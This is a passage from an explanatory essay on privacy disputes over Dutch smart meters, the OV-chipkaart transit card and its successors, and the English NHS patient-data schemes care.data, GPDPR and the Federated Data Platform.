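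The *Invoeringsregeling Energiewet* (Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei, 2025), the climate ministry's rules for introducing the new Energy Act, also changed the rules on detailed readings. Since 1 May 2026, operators have collected quarter-hourly electricity readings for billing and for requests to view or share data, but only from meters with remote reading switched on. The wording could cover every such home, since everybody gets a bill, or only those where a bill or request requires that much detail.

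Operators must now keep a register of the readings they collect, whereas the earlier policy was to leave readings in the meter. They may keep quarter-hourly readings for ten working days, or for two years if the customer asks. They keep one midnight reading per day for two years whether or not the customer asks. The 2011 law had removed daily readings from the standard set for privacy reasons.

### The duty to replace old meters

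The Energy Act came into force on 1 January 2026, and the government repealed the old Electricity and Gas Acts the same day, according to the official law gazette (Staatsblad, 2025). Those Acts contained the right to refuse a smart meter, so their repeal could easily look like the end of that right.

The new law makes people replace old meters because electricity meters must now separately record what a home takes from the grid and what it feeds in (Netbeheer Nederland, 2025). A traditional meter with a rotating disc cannot do this, because the disc turns backwards when solar panels produce more than the home is using. Older digital meters that measure in only one direction must also be replaced.

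RDI's *Vervanging oude energiemeter* (2026), a guide from the inspectorate that enforces the duty, describes the procedure. The operator writes to the household in 2026 or 2027, when it starts replacing meters in the neighbourhood. Replacement is free if the household makes an appointment within six weeks. If the household misses that deadline, the operator may charge for installation and reports the household to the inspectorate. The inspectorate sends a reminder and can eventually order the household to cooperate.

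If the household ignores the order, it has to pay 100 euros, or 550 euros if it has solar panels. The inspectorate checks every three weeks and can collect the payment three times, for a total of up to 300 or 1,650 euros. The household must still comply after paying, and a new order can bring higher amounts. These penalties are meant to make people cooperate, whereas the fine or detention in the 2008 bills would have punished them for refusing.

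Enforcement also requires a new transfer of personal data. In a note published with the advice of the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State, 2025), the minister explains that operators must give the inspectorate the details of people who do not have a suitable meter installed. Under the ministry's rules, these details include the dates of the letters those people received and, if the operator has them, their phone numbers and email addresses.

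### What refusers are protecting

The Dutch inspectorate tells households that they can choose between a smart meter and a digital one, and that they can tell the technician which they want. Under the ministry's rules, if a household refuses a meter with a communication function, the operator must offer one without it, and the old meter remains acceptable until then. NL Times' *Dutch households refusing smart meters face fines up to €1,650* (2026) wrongly describes smart meters as mandatory.

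The article better explains why people refuse digital meters. If a household takes 3,000 kWh from the grid in a year and feeds in 2,000 kWh from its solar panels, a disc meter moves forward by only 1,000 kWh, so the supplier has no record of the electricity fed in. If the supplier charges 10 cents for each kWh fed in, keeping the old meter can save the household 200 euros a year. A digital meter would show both figures even if nobody could read it remotely.

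The penalties reflect this motive. The inspectorate bases them on what people currently gain by delaying replacement, and the penalty for homes with solar panels is more than five times that for other homes. Hart van Nederland's *Weigeraars digitale energiemeter riskeren dwangsom van 1.650 euro* (2026), citing the newspaper AD, reports that about half a million households with solar panels refuse to replace their disc meters. Operators are still sending letters, so some of these households may not yet have received an offer under the new law. The figure is poor evidence of a new privacy backlash, though some of these households may also care about privacy.

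### Reversal or narrowing?

The table compares the four choices of 2011 with the position since 2026.

| Choice in 2011 | Position since 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep a traditional meter | Lost once the operator offers a suitable replacement, but the household may choose a digital meter without remote reading |
| Smart meter with reading switched off | Still available |
| Smart meter with standard readings | Still available, but the rules allow more frequent collection |
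| Consent to more detailed readings | Still available, and operators can reuse some of the data |

This is arguably a reversal. The main concession of 2011 was to abolish the duty to cooperate with installation and the penalty for refusing. Both have returned, and people can no longer refuse a new meter just because they don't want one.

But the new duty does not make households accept remote reading, as the old one would have. A household with a digital meter reads the figures itself. Its supplier learns how much electricity it took and fed in, but not when people were asleep or away. The 2010 memorandum had already allowed operators to replace a refuser's old meter with another that they could not read remotely. The settlement has therefore become narrower, but it still protects people who objected to being monitored at home.

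The redesign has lasted less well for people who accepted a smart meter. Parliament allowed a short list of standard readings and an open-ended exception for managing the grid, and both have since expanded. People can still have the readings switched off, but they have to know the option exists and ask for it.

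## Why were transit cards changed but rarely withdrawn?

Dutch passengers and privacy groups objected to their national travel card for more than a decade. Under pressure, the companies behind it kept journey records for less time, limited their use in marketing and stopped giving them to benefit investigators who had only general powers. The card stayed in use. Operators in Hong Kong, Japan and New York also gave up a disputed use of customer data while their systems kept running. These concessions were fairly easy to make because trains can run without anyone selling data or publishing trip histories. The Dutch companies conceded much less when passengers objected to the check-in record itself.

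### What happens at the gate

The OV-chipkaart is a smart card for Dutch trains, trams, buses and metros. Passengers hold it against a reader at the start and end of a journey, and the system deducts the fare from their balance. Trans Link Systems (now Translink), a company set up by the transport operators, runs the central database. According to GISWatch's *RFID cards for public transport in the Netherlands*, one of the main reasons for the project was to learn how people used each line so that the operators could run the lines more efficiently.

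The government listed what a check-in record contains in its answers to members of parliament, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Verhoeven en Schonis* (2019). The reader records the chip's electronic identifier, the station, the time, the ticket type, the class of travel, the amount paid and the balance. It also records technical details such as a sequence number, which helps the companies find gaps left by broken equipment. A conductor's inspection creates a record too. The operator then passes the data to Translink, which processes the payment.

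Bart Jacobs, a Dutch computer scientist quoted in GISWatch, objected to the chip card's fixed identifier. Unlike a paper ticket, theIC card presents the same number at every gate, so the database can link all journeys made with that card.

### Why the "anonymous" card could be traced

Passengers could buy a personal card, which carried their name and photograph, or an anonymous one, which they could get without giving a name. In 2013 there were 7.7 million personal and 5 million anonymous cards in use, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Veldhoven* (2013). But an anonymous card also has a fixed chip number. Here are some invented records from one such card:

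| Day | Check-in | Check-out |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 07:41, Leiden | 07:56, The Hague |
| Monday | 17:34, The Hague | 17:49, Leiden |
| Tuesday | 07:41, Leiden | 07:56, The Hague |
| Tuesday | 13:05, The Hague | 13:22, hospital stop |

The table contains no name, but a colleague who knows that someone takes the 07:41 from Leiden and left early on Tuesday could identify the traveller. That one match would also identify every other journey under the same number, which is about 660 in 18 months for a commuter who travels to work and back 220 days a year.

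Paying by bank card can also provide the match. If somebody adds 20 euros to an anonymous card, the travel system records the new balance and the bank records whose account paid. NRC Next's *Your jealous ex knows exactly where you travel anonymously* (2013) reported that Trans Link Systems or the government could use such a payment to find the cardholder. Translink told the government in 2019 that it could not find a passenger's name and address, even after a bank-card payment. Both claims may be right, because an investigator who can demand records from both the bank and Translink might identify a passenger when Translink alone could not.

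Avoiding bank payments was inconvenient. GISWatch reported that most machines took coins but not notes, and Jacobs called the anonymous card "a sad joke". Refunds could also link a card to its passenger. In a court plea published by the campaign group Privacy First (2017), a passenger complained that to claim money back for a delay he had to let staff scan his card's number, and would then have to buy a new card to be anonymous again.

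The government accepted in 2013 that journeys on an anonymous card could be personal data, but added that several people might share a card, so the journeys didn't necessarily belong to one person. This argument is fair for a card that a family keeps for visitors, but weak for one that a commuter uses every day. Trans Link Systems didn't know how many cards were shared.

### The broken chip and the migration plan

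The first public crisis was about fraud. *New $2B Dutch Transport Card is Insecure*, published by Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, describes attacks by three separate research groups on a project that had already cost about $2 billion. Researchers in Amsterdam found weaknesses in the disposable card in 2007, and a researcher in Nijmegen later cloned one on Dutch television. A third group worked out the secret encryption method of the reusable plastic card, whose keys were short enough for a computer to search through.

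The weak chip was a privacy problem too. It gave its number to any card reader, including one that anybody could buy for ten euros, and a stranger could also read the card's last few journeys. An outside assessment, reported in UVASRG's *Dutch OV-Card's Weaknesses Confirmed* (2008), confirmed the weaknesses in April 2008 and recommended moving to better cards and letting independent experts review the plans.

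The transport ministry could enforce this advice because local and regional operators still had to accept the *strippenkaart*, the old paper ticket. It refused to lift that requirement until the companies had an approved plan for replacing the chip. Royal Holloway's *Migration Plan Review for the Dutch OV-Chipkaart* (2010) found the first plan too slow for a threat that might grow quickly. Under the revised plan, the companies would start technical preparations at once, replace cards gradually, and speed up if they detected serious fraud. The review estimated that the companies could be ready by November 2010 if they began in February and accepted several recommendations.

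The government made the end of paper tickets conditional on the security of the chip. A better chip would make cards harder to clone, but it would still send a record of each journey to the central database.

### Marketing, retention and the operators' reasons

The data protection authority had been negotiating with the companies about that database since 2005. NLnet's *OV-Chipkaart* (2008), a project page from a Dutch internet foundation, says the companies planned to use individual journeys for direct marketing and that the authority considered this unlawful. The authority's own account, College Bescherming Persoonsgegevens' *Bewaartermijnen OV-chipkaart gegevens* (2012), describes the compromise the two sides reached in 2008. Marketing departments could use a limited set of filtered or derived data, but needed a passenger's unambiguous consent to use detailed journey data.

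In early 2010 a group of students complained to the authority. Dutch students could travel free on certain days, and the group argued that the companies had no reason to record students' trips on those days, because there was no fare to calculate. It also objected to the companies keeping the data for seven years. The authority investigated Trans Link Systems, the national railway NS, and the city operators in Amsterdam and Rotterdam.

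The Dutch data protection authority published its findings in December 2010. It found that Trans Link Systems, Amsterdam's GVB and Rotterdam's RET kept journey data for too long, and that NS gave students the impression that they had to check in when they didn't. DutchNews.nl's *Public transport firms keep passenger chip card details too long* (2010) reported that GVB kept data for 18 months and RET for 24, or up to 36 and 60 months respectively in fraud cases. Trans Link Systems cut its retention period from seven years to two. In July 2011 the authority threatened NS with penalties of up to 375,000 euros if it did not inform students properly by the end of the year.

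Some members of parliament wanted a much shorter limit. Aptroot and Verhoeven (2011), in *Motie van de leden Aptroot en Verhoeven*, proposed three months unless the cardholder chose longer. They argued that the companies could divide revenue and study passenger flows without keeping each person's journeys. The ministry consulted the authority, which replied in 2012 that it had no objection to shorter periods but saw no reason to change its earlier conclusions. It had accepted these periods, among others:

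| Company | Reason for keeping the data | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GVB | Complaints, claims and refunds | 6 months |
| GVB | Revenue administration and analysis | 18 months |
| Trans Link Systems | Settling payments between companies, refunds, automatic top-ups | 18 months |
| Trans Link Systems | Blocking lost cards, providing journey statements, tax | 24 months |
| NS | Customer service connected with passengers' tax | 24 months |
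| RET | Customer service, tax, market research, developing services | 24 months |

Some of these reasons are strong. A company needs to know where a journey started and ended to charge by distance, and it can't correct a wrong charge if it has deleted the record. Passengers also use old journey records to claim expenses or complete tax returns. But that reason applies only to passengers who want the records, and the motion would have let them ask for longer storage. Market research is a weaker reason to keep identifiable journeys for two years, since planners mostly need to know how many people travelled. By 2017 Translink itself limited storage of all journey data to 18 months.

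### A journey history without a password

In December 2012 Trans Link Systems began letting holders of anonymous cards see their journeys online. NRC Next reported in April 2013 that anyone could see a card's journeys by entering its number and expiry date, both printed on the card. New check-ins appeared almost immediately, and the cardholder received no warning. Personal cards had slightly more protection because the website also asked for a date of birth and postcode.

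A passenger named Edo-Martijn Janssen had found a related weakness on the NS website. He opened an account as Pietje Puk, the Dutch equivalent of Joe Bloggs, gave the NS head office as his address, and followed his relatives' journeys. NS at least required somebody to hold an anonymous card against a ticket machine first. Janssen thought the other website could help a jealous partner or an employer checking on someone who had called in sick.

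Trans Link Systems said that consumer organisations had asked for the service. The company knew nothing else about the holder of an anonymous card, so it could not ask for any other details. This was a real difficulty, but the company could have required people to present the card at a machine, as NS did. Privacy First suggested emailing people when somebody linked their card to another account, although that would only work if the company had their email address.

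The government declined to act, noting in its 2013 answers that almost 60,000 people had registered for the service and that Trans Link Systems had received no complaints, even after the press reports. These figures show that people wanted to see their journeys, but not that they accepted such weak protection. Someone whose partner was secretly reading her journey history wouldn't have known to complain.

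Stientje van Veldhoven, the member of parliament who had asked for better protection, was state secretary for transport by 2019. In her answers that year, she defended the system and said that all its data processing complied with European data protection law.

### Students under investigation

When the card was introduced, the company promised to give passengers' data to third parties only on the orders of the public prosecution service. DutchNews.nl's *Travel card group handed information about students to fraud investigators* (2017), citing the newspaper de Volkskrant, reported that the company had broken this promise by giving data to DUO, the agency that manages student grants. Students who lived away from home received larger grants than those who lived with their parents, and DUO used records of their journeys to check where they really lived.

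The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jetten en Verhoeven* (2017) gives the government's account. Since August 2015, DUO had requested travel data on 377 students and concluded that 307 of them had abused the grant. It requested the data only after a general investigation and a home visit had left serious doubts. Translink then supplied the student's name, date of birth and card number, and the time and place of each check-in and check-out.

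This use was fairly targeted, and four out of five requests ended in a finding of abuse. But DUO made those findings itself, and it had obtained the data under general supervisory powers. On 8 May 2017 a court in The Hague ruled that these powers were not a specific enough legal basis and that using the journey data violated Article 8, the same right to private life that opponents of compulsory smart meters had invoked. Translink ended its agreement with DUO and stopped supplying data to other supervisory bodies that relied only on those powers. Municipalities and the agency that pays state pensions had previously requested data.

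The police could still obtain journeys under criminal law or to find missing people. Translink didn't count these requests or tell the passengers concerned.

The appeal court was less strict about the use of journeys as evidence. In one case decided by Centrale Raad van Beroep (2018), the education ministry had reclaimed 614.34 euros from a student. Its inspectors had lacked the authority to investigate him, so the ministry requested about a year and a half of his journeys instead. Nearly every day, his first and last stop was within walking distance of his parents' home. The court held that such data could in principle support a decision but would rarely be enough alone, and it ruled for the student, who had an explanation for his travel.

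### The season-ticket rulings

The complaint about season tickets went further, because it challenged the railway's own recording of journeys. The passenger in the 2017 plea said in a later appeal, published by Privacy First (2019), that nobody had recorded his train journeys before 9 July 2014. From that date he could use his off-peak discount only with a personal card. He said that keeping his journeys private would cost him 66 per cent more, because the anonymous card didn't carry the discount.

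He objected to a record of where and when he travelled, though he didn't mind NS having his name and address as a subscriber. The government replied that NS couldn't offer the discount on a card that several people might share, because NS had priced it for one person's use.

Two courts ruled against passengers in 2019, on 30 August and 5 September. According to the government's summary, the judges accepted that NS needed the data to carry out its contract with the passenger, because otherwise it couldn't check whether someone had paid the correct fare, checked in properly or misused the discount. This reasoning is convincing for the period in which NS calculates and checks the fare, but less clearly justifies keeping the journey data for months afterwards. Papers published by Privacy First (2021) show that the dispute continued to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which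 planned to hear three appeals about privacy in public transport in February 2021.

### Anonymity under OVpay

The OV-chipkaart will disappear in 2027 for technical reasons, not because of privacy. EenVandaag's *Hoe verschilt nieuwe OVpay van huidige OV-chipkaart?* (2026) explains that its technology is out of date. Under its successor, OVpay, passengers check in with a bank card, a phone or a new travel card called the OV-pas. Hart van Nederland's *2027 wordt het jaar dat de OV-chipkaart verdwijnt* (2026) says that students and NS season-ticket holders must switch to the OV-pas, while others can choose. OVpay accounted for 28 per cent of journeys by mid-October, according to Nieuws.nl's *OVpay gebruikt voor ruim een kwart van alle ov-reizen* (2026).

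Sales of the old anonymous card ended on 1 July (Nieuws.nl, *Anonieme OV-chipkaart vanaf juli niet meer te koop*, 2026). The government had told the Tweede Kamer that passengers would also be able to travel anonymously with an OV-pas. RefugeeHelp, an information site for refugees, describes how to order one without an account, but the buyer pays online and has it delivered, which would usually involve a bank account and an address. According to *Travelling with OVpay*, a guide from the national journey planner 9292, passengers top up the card through an OVpay account. Anonymous travel may therefore be possible but take some effort.

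The new system separates the companies' records better. Keolis (2025), one of the operators, explains in its privacy statement that Translink gives each company a different identifier for the same OV-pas. If Amsterdam's tram company knows a card as 381 and the railway as 902, they can't combine its journeys by comparing numbers. Translink's central system still assigns both numbers and adds up the day's fares.

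Bank card details are similarly replaced with a pseudonym. In an earlier version of the statement, Keolis (2024) acknowledges that an organisation with additional data might link a pseudonym to a bank card and then see the journeys made with that card. The companies have agreed on measures to reduce this risk.

### Octopus, Suica and OMNY

Hong Kong's Octopus card pays for transport and shopping. In 2010 the public learned that the company behind it had sold customers' personal details to business partners for marketing. The details came from its rewards scheme, in which people registered to collect points, and the sales were unrelated to charging fares. The company stopped the sales and its chief executive resigned, but people continued to use the card. Hong Kong later tightened its law on the use of personal data in direct marketing.

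In 2013 the Japanese railway company JR East sold data from its Suica transit card to Hitachi, which planned to offer businesses analyses of the people who used each station. JR East had removed names and replaced the card numbers, but the data still showed where and when each card had travelled, along with the holder's age and sex. Customers complained that JR East had not told them about the sale. The company first let customers opt out, then withheld further data from Hitachi.

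Replacing one card number with another leaves the pattern of journeys intact, so the Leiden commuter would still be recognisable. Japan later changed its privacy law to create a category of anonymously processed information, which lets companies share data of this kind without each person's consent but under stricter conditions. Companies must process the data to a set standard, and the recipient may not try to identify anyone.

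New York's OMNY system lets passengers pay by tapping a bank card. In 2023 journalists showed that anyone with a passenger's card number and expiry date could look up that passenger's recent trips on the OMNY website. The flaw was almost the same as the one in the Netherlands ten years earlier, and may have been worse, since people give their bank card details to shops and relatives. The transport authority removed the trip-history page, so passengers lost a convenient way to check their trips but could still tap in as before.

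### Why the cards survived

Transit cards survived disputes even where passengers could still use other tickets. Dutch paper tickets were still valid when researchers broke the card's chip, passengers in Hong Kong and Japan could still buy single tickets during their disputes, and New York still accepted its older MetroCard in 2023. Removing old tickets can make a card harder to resist, though. It probably weakened the Dutch protest over season tickets, since from July 2014 a discount holder who objected had to pay more or stop taking the train, while a household that refused a smart meter still had electricity.

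The money already spent is a better explanation for the Dutch response in 2008. The 2 billion dollars could not be recovered, but the readers and gates were still useful, and abandoning the system would have meant paying for another one. Royal Holloway's review gives some direct evidence of this pressure. The companies had few chips to choose from because the new one also had to work with the old chip's protocol. This shows that existing equipment limited the repair, but not that ministers seriously considered scrapping the card and decided it would cost too much. The companies are now replacing the card anyway, so the investment prolonged its use only for a limited time.

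The third explanation, that operators could remove the use people objected to without stopping the service, fits the cases best. In the Netherlands, the student and season-ticket disputes involved the same investment and the same passengers, but they ended differently. Translink could stop supplying data to DUO without disrupting train service. NS couldn't stop recording season-ticket journeys without changing how it charged for them and checked for misuse, and passengers lost that dispute. The operators abroad, like Translink, could drop the disputed use and keep the service running.

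But operators don't always adopt a remedy, even an easy one. The Dutch company Trans Link Systems could have protected its journey page in 2013, or removed it, as New York later did with its own. The company saw no drop in registrations, and the government left the matter to the regulator. By contrast, the students had a court ruling on their side, and a regulator pursued the companies for years to get the earlier limits on marketing and storage.

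Timing also mattered. In 2011, GISWatch advised people to protest while a system was still being designed, and doubted that objections would still change the OV-chipkaart's main characteristics. The move to OVpay gave the Dutch companies a chance to redesign the system. They separated the operators' records but kept Translink's central record.

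## Why has sharing patient records in England met repeated resistance?

The English health service has tried three times since 2013 to bring patients' records together nationally. It closed the first scheme, care.data, in 2016 after suspending it for more than two years. In 2021 it dropped the start date for the second after more than a million people opted out in one month. The third, the Federated Data Platform, runs in 139 NHS trusts, which manage hospitals and other services. After a campaign against the platform's American supplier, Palantir, the government has promised to put the contract out to tender again.

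### What care.data would have collected

Family doctors, or GPs, usually keep the fullest record of a patient's health. The health service had been supplying hospital records to outside organisations since the late 1990s, according to *What actually happened with care.data?*, a chronology by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential. Care.data would link GP records to these hospital records. A researcher studying whether a drug prevents heart attacks may find the prescription in the GP's record and the heart attack in the hospital's, so she needs both records and has to know that they belong to the same person.

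The Health and Social Care Act 2012 set up the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC) and gave it the power to obtain identifiable records from GP practices. Under the plan Carter and colleagues describe, software would extract data on most routine consultations every month. The extract would include each patient's NHS number, date of birth and postcode so the centre could match it with hospital records. Researchers could apply to use the data, and requests for sensitive, identifiable records would get an extra review.

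Five of the programme's six official aims concerned matters such as better care, patient choice and accountability. The sixth was to grow the economy by attracting health research to England from around the world.

### A leaflet without a form

NHS England, which ran the programme, first planned to inform patients with posters in GP surgeries. The Information Commissioner objected that posters would not meet the legal duty to tell people how an organisation uses their data. The health service had written to every patient about an earlier scheme, the Summary Care Record, but this time NHS England chose to send each household an unaddressed leaflet.

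According to medConfidential, a leading opponent of care.data, the leaflet reached only homes that had not opted out of junk mail, and it often arrived folded inside pizza adverts. Carter and colleagues also thought people might have mistaken it for junk mail. In a poll after the delivery, only about 30 per cent of the public had any idea the scheme existed.

The leaflet described the benefits of sharing data but not the risks, although the HSCIC had acknowledged a small risk that somebody could identify patients with rare diseases. It mentioned care.data only when directing readers to a website, and it had no opt-out form. Patients who wanted to opt out had to raise it with their GP, who got no extra time or money for these conversations.

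### The insurers and the suspension

Officials then gave assurances that evidence undermined. In a BBC radio debate with medConfidential, an NHS England director said there had been no data losses in over 25 years. Freedom of information requests revealed major losses in every year for which there were records. Officials also said that GP data would be as safe as hospital data and that insurers would never use it. According to medConfidential, within 48 hours a report was released by insurers who had used hospital data supplied by the HSCIC's predecessor.

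Care.data had not yet collected any records, and the insurers had not used it. But officials had cited the hospital system as proof that GP records would be safe, so that system's failings weakened the case for the new scheme.

On 18 February 2014, NHS England announced that it was suspending care.data, at first for six months. In medConfidential's chronology, the insurers' report comes before the suspension, but the national press took up the insurance story several days after the announcement. The story therefore probably did more to prevent a restart than to cause the pause.

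The government made several changes in the meantime. The HSCIC reviewed its past data releases and began publishing a register of new ones. Parliament restricted the use of patient data to providing care or promoting health, a phrase that medConfidential considers vague enough to allow some marketing. In November 2014 the health secretary appointed a National Data Guardian to oversee the use of health and care data. NHS England chose four areas for a trial and drafted a letter, with an opt-out form, for every patient.

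The care.data trial was due to begin in September 2015. Two days after the planned start, the government announced another review, this time of consent. It published the review in July 2016 and closed the programme the same month.

### Two types of objection, and 700,000 that nobody applied

Patients could object to care.data in two ways. A type 1 objection kept identifiable data from leaving the GP practice for any purpose except the patient's own care. A type 2 objection stopped the HSCIC from passing on identifiable data, including hospital data, for purposes beyond that care. The HSCIC would still have received a copy of the GP record of any patient who registered only a type 2 objection.

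GPs recorded type 2 objections from January 2014, but the HSCIC did not start applying them until 29 April 2016. The Information Commissioner's Office estimated that the delay affected about 700,000 patients. The HSCIC lacked both the technical means to collect the objections from practices and the legal instructions to act on them. Officials also worried that the wording of the objections, taken literally, might block data the health service needed for patients' own care, such as data used to invite them to cancer screening.

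This undermined NHS England's main assurance, that opting out would not affect a patient's care. In summer 2015, according to medConfidential, the head of the programme told its advisory group that somebody had "vetoed" the promise, which turned out to be false. Meanwhile the centre was treating people who had refused as if they had said nothing.

The figure of 700,000 for care.data was an estimate of type 2 objections alone, not of everyone who objected, and it was made before the centre could collect them. The first published counts, in 2016, came to about 1.2 million. No national total exists for type 1 objections. *Medical Records* (Bethell, 2021), a health minister's written answer to Parliament in July 2021, confirmed that the government did not hold that figure centrally. Even if both totals were available, adding them together would count many people twice, since a patient could register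 both types of objection.

The health service replaced the type 2 objection with the national data opt-out in 2018. According to Full Fact's *What’s happening with your NHS data?*, existing type 2 objections should have been converted automatically. Later counts of opt-outs therefore include people who first objected to care.data.

### Was poor communication to blame?

Carter and colleagues give three reasons why care.data never obtained a social licence, the public's informal permission.

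Their first explanation is that NHS England gave people little reason to trust it. When patients join a medical study, a proper form and a credible institution reassure them that somebody is looking after their interests. NHS England's anonymous leaflet, which came with no form, gave people the opposite impression.

Under care.data, a copy of what patients told their GP in confidence would also leave the surgery every month, and the GP could not prevent this unless the patient opted out. A patient may say less about her drinking under those conditions.

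The third reason is doubt about whether the scheme served the public good. People who give data to help other patients may resent someone else profiting from it, and the programme's own aims linked research to economic growth. The phrase "within the NHS" was not very reassuring either, because private contractors provide some NHS services.

A simpler explanation is that NHS England communicated badly. A lot of evidence supports this, including the pizza adverts and the 70 per cent of people who did not know about the scheme. If so, a personal letter and a better campaign could have saved care.data.

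Opposition grew as people learned more about the programme. GPs, who understood medical records better than most patients, were among those worried about losing control of them. A franker leaflet would also have had to explain that outside companies could obtain patient data. Carter and colleagues conclude that the leaflet's lack of detail probably did not directly cause the opposition, though it showed how little the planners understood about trust.

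During the long pause, the advisory group soon agreed to write to every patient, Phil Booth of medConfidential told MPs in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021). He said it then spent two years working out what to say and making sure it would be true. NHS England would have struggled to explain the rules clearly while it was still deciding them.

Carter and colleagues wrote their three-part explanation after the suspension and did not measure how many people objected for each reason, so it cannot show which reason mattered most. They point to Scotland, where researchers and officials consulted the public and adjusted the safeguards to the risk of each project, without new legislation. The contrast is useful, but one example from a smaller health system does not prove that the same approach would have worked in England.

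### Six weeks to opt out in 2021

The next attempt was General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR). NHS Digital, as the HSCIC was now called, launched it on 12 May 2021. Patients had until 23 June to opt out, and the collection was due to start on 1 July, according to a parliamentary briefing by the BMA (the doctors' union) and the RCGP (the professional body for GPs).

NHS Digital had learned some lessons from care.data. The companies that run GPs' computer systems would pseudonymise the data before sending it, replacing details such as the NHS number with a code. An independent group with lay members now reviewed applications to use patient data, and NHS Digital published the group's minutes and a log of data releases. Martin Landray, an Oxford professor who helped lead a large trial of Covid treatments, told the committee that NHS Digital had become much more professional since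 2014.

In other respects the new plan was more intrusive. Booth pointed out that care.data had a defined list of data that left out many sensitive items. GPDPR would take almost the whole coded history, though not doctors' free-text notes or scanned images. Landray defended the wider scope, arguing that leaving out conditions such as depression or sexually transmitted infections would make it harder to find treatments for them.

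Pseudonymising the data did not settle the argument. A record without a name may still include the dates when a woman gave birth, so anyone who knows her children's birthdays could look for a match. Booth thought this would identify a good proportion of women with two children. Landray replied that such a search was illegal and that nobody could pick out ordinary people just by looking through a very large number of records. Both can be right, because the law deters such searches but doesn't make them impossible. NHS Digital's own audits had found customers breaking their data agreements and, in some cases, the law.

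NHS Digital also did not write to each patient, repeating the mistake that had most damaged care.data's opt-out. Nicola Perrin of the Association of Medical Research Charities said that officials had planned a long period of public engagement early in 2020, but Covid stopped it. She said the pandemic then made them feel that the need for the data was urgent and that people would be more accepting. She thought they had misjudged this.

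### The surge in opt-outs

The number of national data opt-outs rose by 1,275,153 in June 2021, according to NHS Digital (2021). The figures below show why reports of the total differ.

| Date | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Type 2 objections not applied, estimate | about 700,000 |
| 2016 | Type 2 objections, first counts | about 1.2 million |
| 1 May 2021 | National data opt-outs | just under 1.7 million |
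| 1 June 2021 | National data opt-outs | 1,757,764 |
| 1 July 2021 | National data opt-outs | 3,032,917 |
| 13 July 2021 | National data opt-outs | 3,066,543 |

The July total was 4.97 per cent of people registered with a GP, up from 2.89 per cent a month earlier. Those percentages imply about 61 million registered patients, more than the population of England, so the July total would be slightly above 5 per cent of the population.

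The national opt-out had no deadline, and it would not have stopped NHS Digital from copying GP records. Only a type 1 objection would have done that. Booth guessed that roughly as many people had registered one. Some of those who rushed to use the national opt-out in June may not have realised that it would not stop the collection.

The surge is another test of the communication theory. Perrin thought too little communication was the obvious failure, and Computer Weekly reported in late July that about half of adults in England were unaware of the scheme. But Perrin also described people who knew about it and supported using data for research, yet did not believe that research and planning would be the only uses. A campaign about the benefits would not have reassured them, because they already accepted the benefits.

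Much of their suspicion concerned companies. Booth said that, under existing contracts, NHS Digital gave copies of pseudonymised records to firms that sold analysis to others, including drug companies, and that the public had no full list of those customers. The committee's chairman, Jeremy Hunt, pressed him on what was wrong with a drug company using patient data to develop a cure. Booth did not object to that use, but he did object to supplying the same data for marketing. Perrin thought that marketing work such as estimating how many people might need a drug would rely on combined, anonymous figures. Patients feared that they would be sent adverts because of their illness or that insurers would see their records, and NHS Digital had ruled out both unless patients consented.

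### New conditions and no date

On 8 June NHS Digital postponed the collection by two months, to 1 September. On 19 July the government dropped that date as well. Churchill (2021), in *GP Data for Planning and Research*, a letter from a health minister to all GPs, committed NHS Digital to start only when:

1. it could delete a patient's data if she opted out after the upload
2. it had cleared the backlog of opt-outs
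3. it had built a trusted research environment
4. a campaign had made patients more aware of the scheme

NHS Digital's *New plans to increase protection and strengthen security for GP data collection* (2021) lists three tests, but the letter lists four. Jo Churchill, the minister, also withdrew the formal notice for the collection and postponed the planned abolition of type 1 objections by at least a year.

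The trusted research environment was the most important change. Until then, NHS Digital had sent customers a copy of the data and relied on contracts and audits to control what they did with it. In a trusted research environment, the records stay on a secure system where approved researchers analyse them, and staff check the results before researchers take them away. A researcher could take away the finding that 12 per cent of patients on a drug had a stroke, but not the patients' records. NHS Digital would also publish who had run which query.

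Booth welcomed the promise and reminded MPs that medConfidential had asked for a safe setting in 2014. The HSCIC started work on one at the time. If it had finished, NHS Digital could have offered this protection when GPDPR launched instead of conceding it after the opt-outs. NHS Digital had been forced to redesign the scheme, but the redesign existed only on paper and the scheme no longer had a start date.

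### What the delays cost research

Nobody has calculated how many discoveries England lost by not having a national collection of GP records. The best evidence comes from the pandemic, when the government temporarily allowed researchers to use these records.

Landray's trial, RECOVERY, showed that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives among patients severely ill with Covid. It linked 25 datasets from all four UK nations. GP records had the best information on ethnicity, so the researchers used them to check how well treatments worked in different ethnic groups. They also planned to use GP records to study whether dexamethasone affected long Covid, since people with lasting breathlessness or fatigue usually go to their GP.

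Churchill's letter went further and claimed that nobody could have made the dexamethasone discovery without GP data. Landray described a narrower role for the data, and the trial succeeded without GPDPR. The emergency rules covered only Covid, and Landray made a stronger argument by asking why researchers could not do the same for cancer, diabetes and heart disease.

Small studies are a poor substitute for some of this work. Landray said doctors had long used data from about 5,000 people near Boston, Massachusetts, to decide who should take cholesterol-lowering statins. A national collection would cover groups that such studies miss, and would spare researchers and GPs from dealing with many separate arrangements. The delay slowed research with GP data and reduced its scale, but did not stop it. Opt-outs can also make the data less useful by leaving a less representative group of patients.

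### What the Federated Data Platform does

NHS England awarded the contract for the Federated Data Platform in 2023 to a group of companies led by Palantir, an American data-analytics firm. The deal is worth up to 330 million pounds over seven years. Palantir also works for the Israeli military and for US immigration enforcement, which is a major reason for the campaign against it.

The platform brings together information that hospitals keep in separate systems. A manager planning next week's operations can see the waiting list, the free operating theatres and the available beds in one place. Each trust, and each regional planning body that joins, has its own section of the platform, and NHS England has a national one.

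This design avoided some of the earlier disputes. The national platform did not copy GP records, and it was mainly meant to help run hospitals rather than supply data to researchers. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told the Health and Social Care Committee on 16 June 2026 that she thought the platform had also involved the public more than earlier programmes had (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

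At the same hearing, however, an MP cited a press report that the chair of several London hospital trusts had argued for extending Palantir's work to GP data, which the contract did not cover. Nothing in the evidence shows that NHS England adopted the idea, but people who fear function creep would naturally notice the proposal.

### Who could see identifiable records

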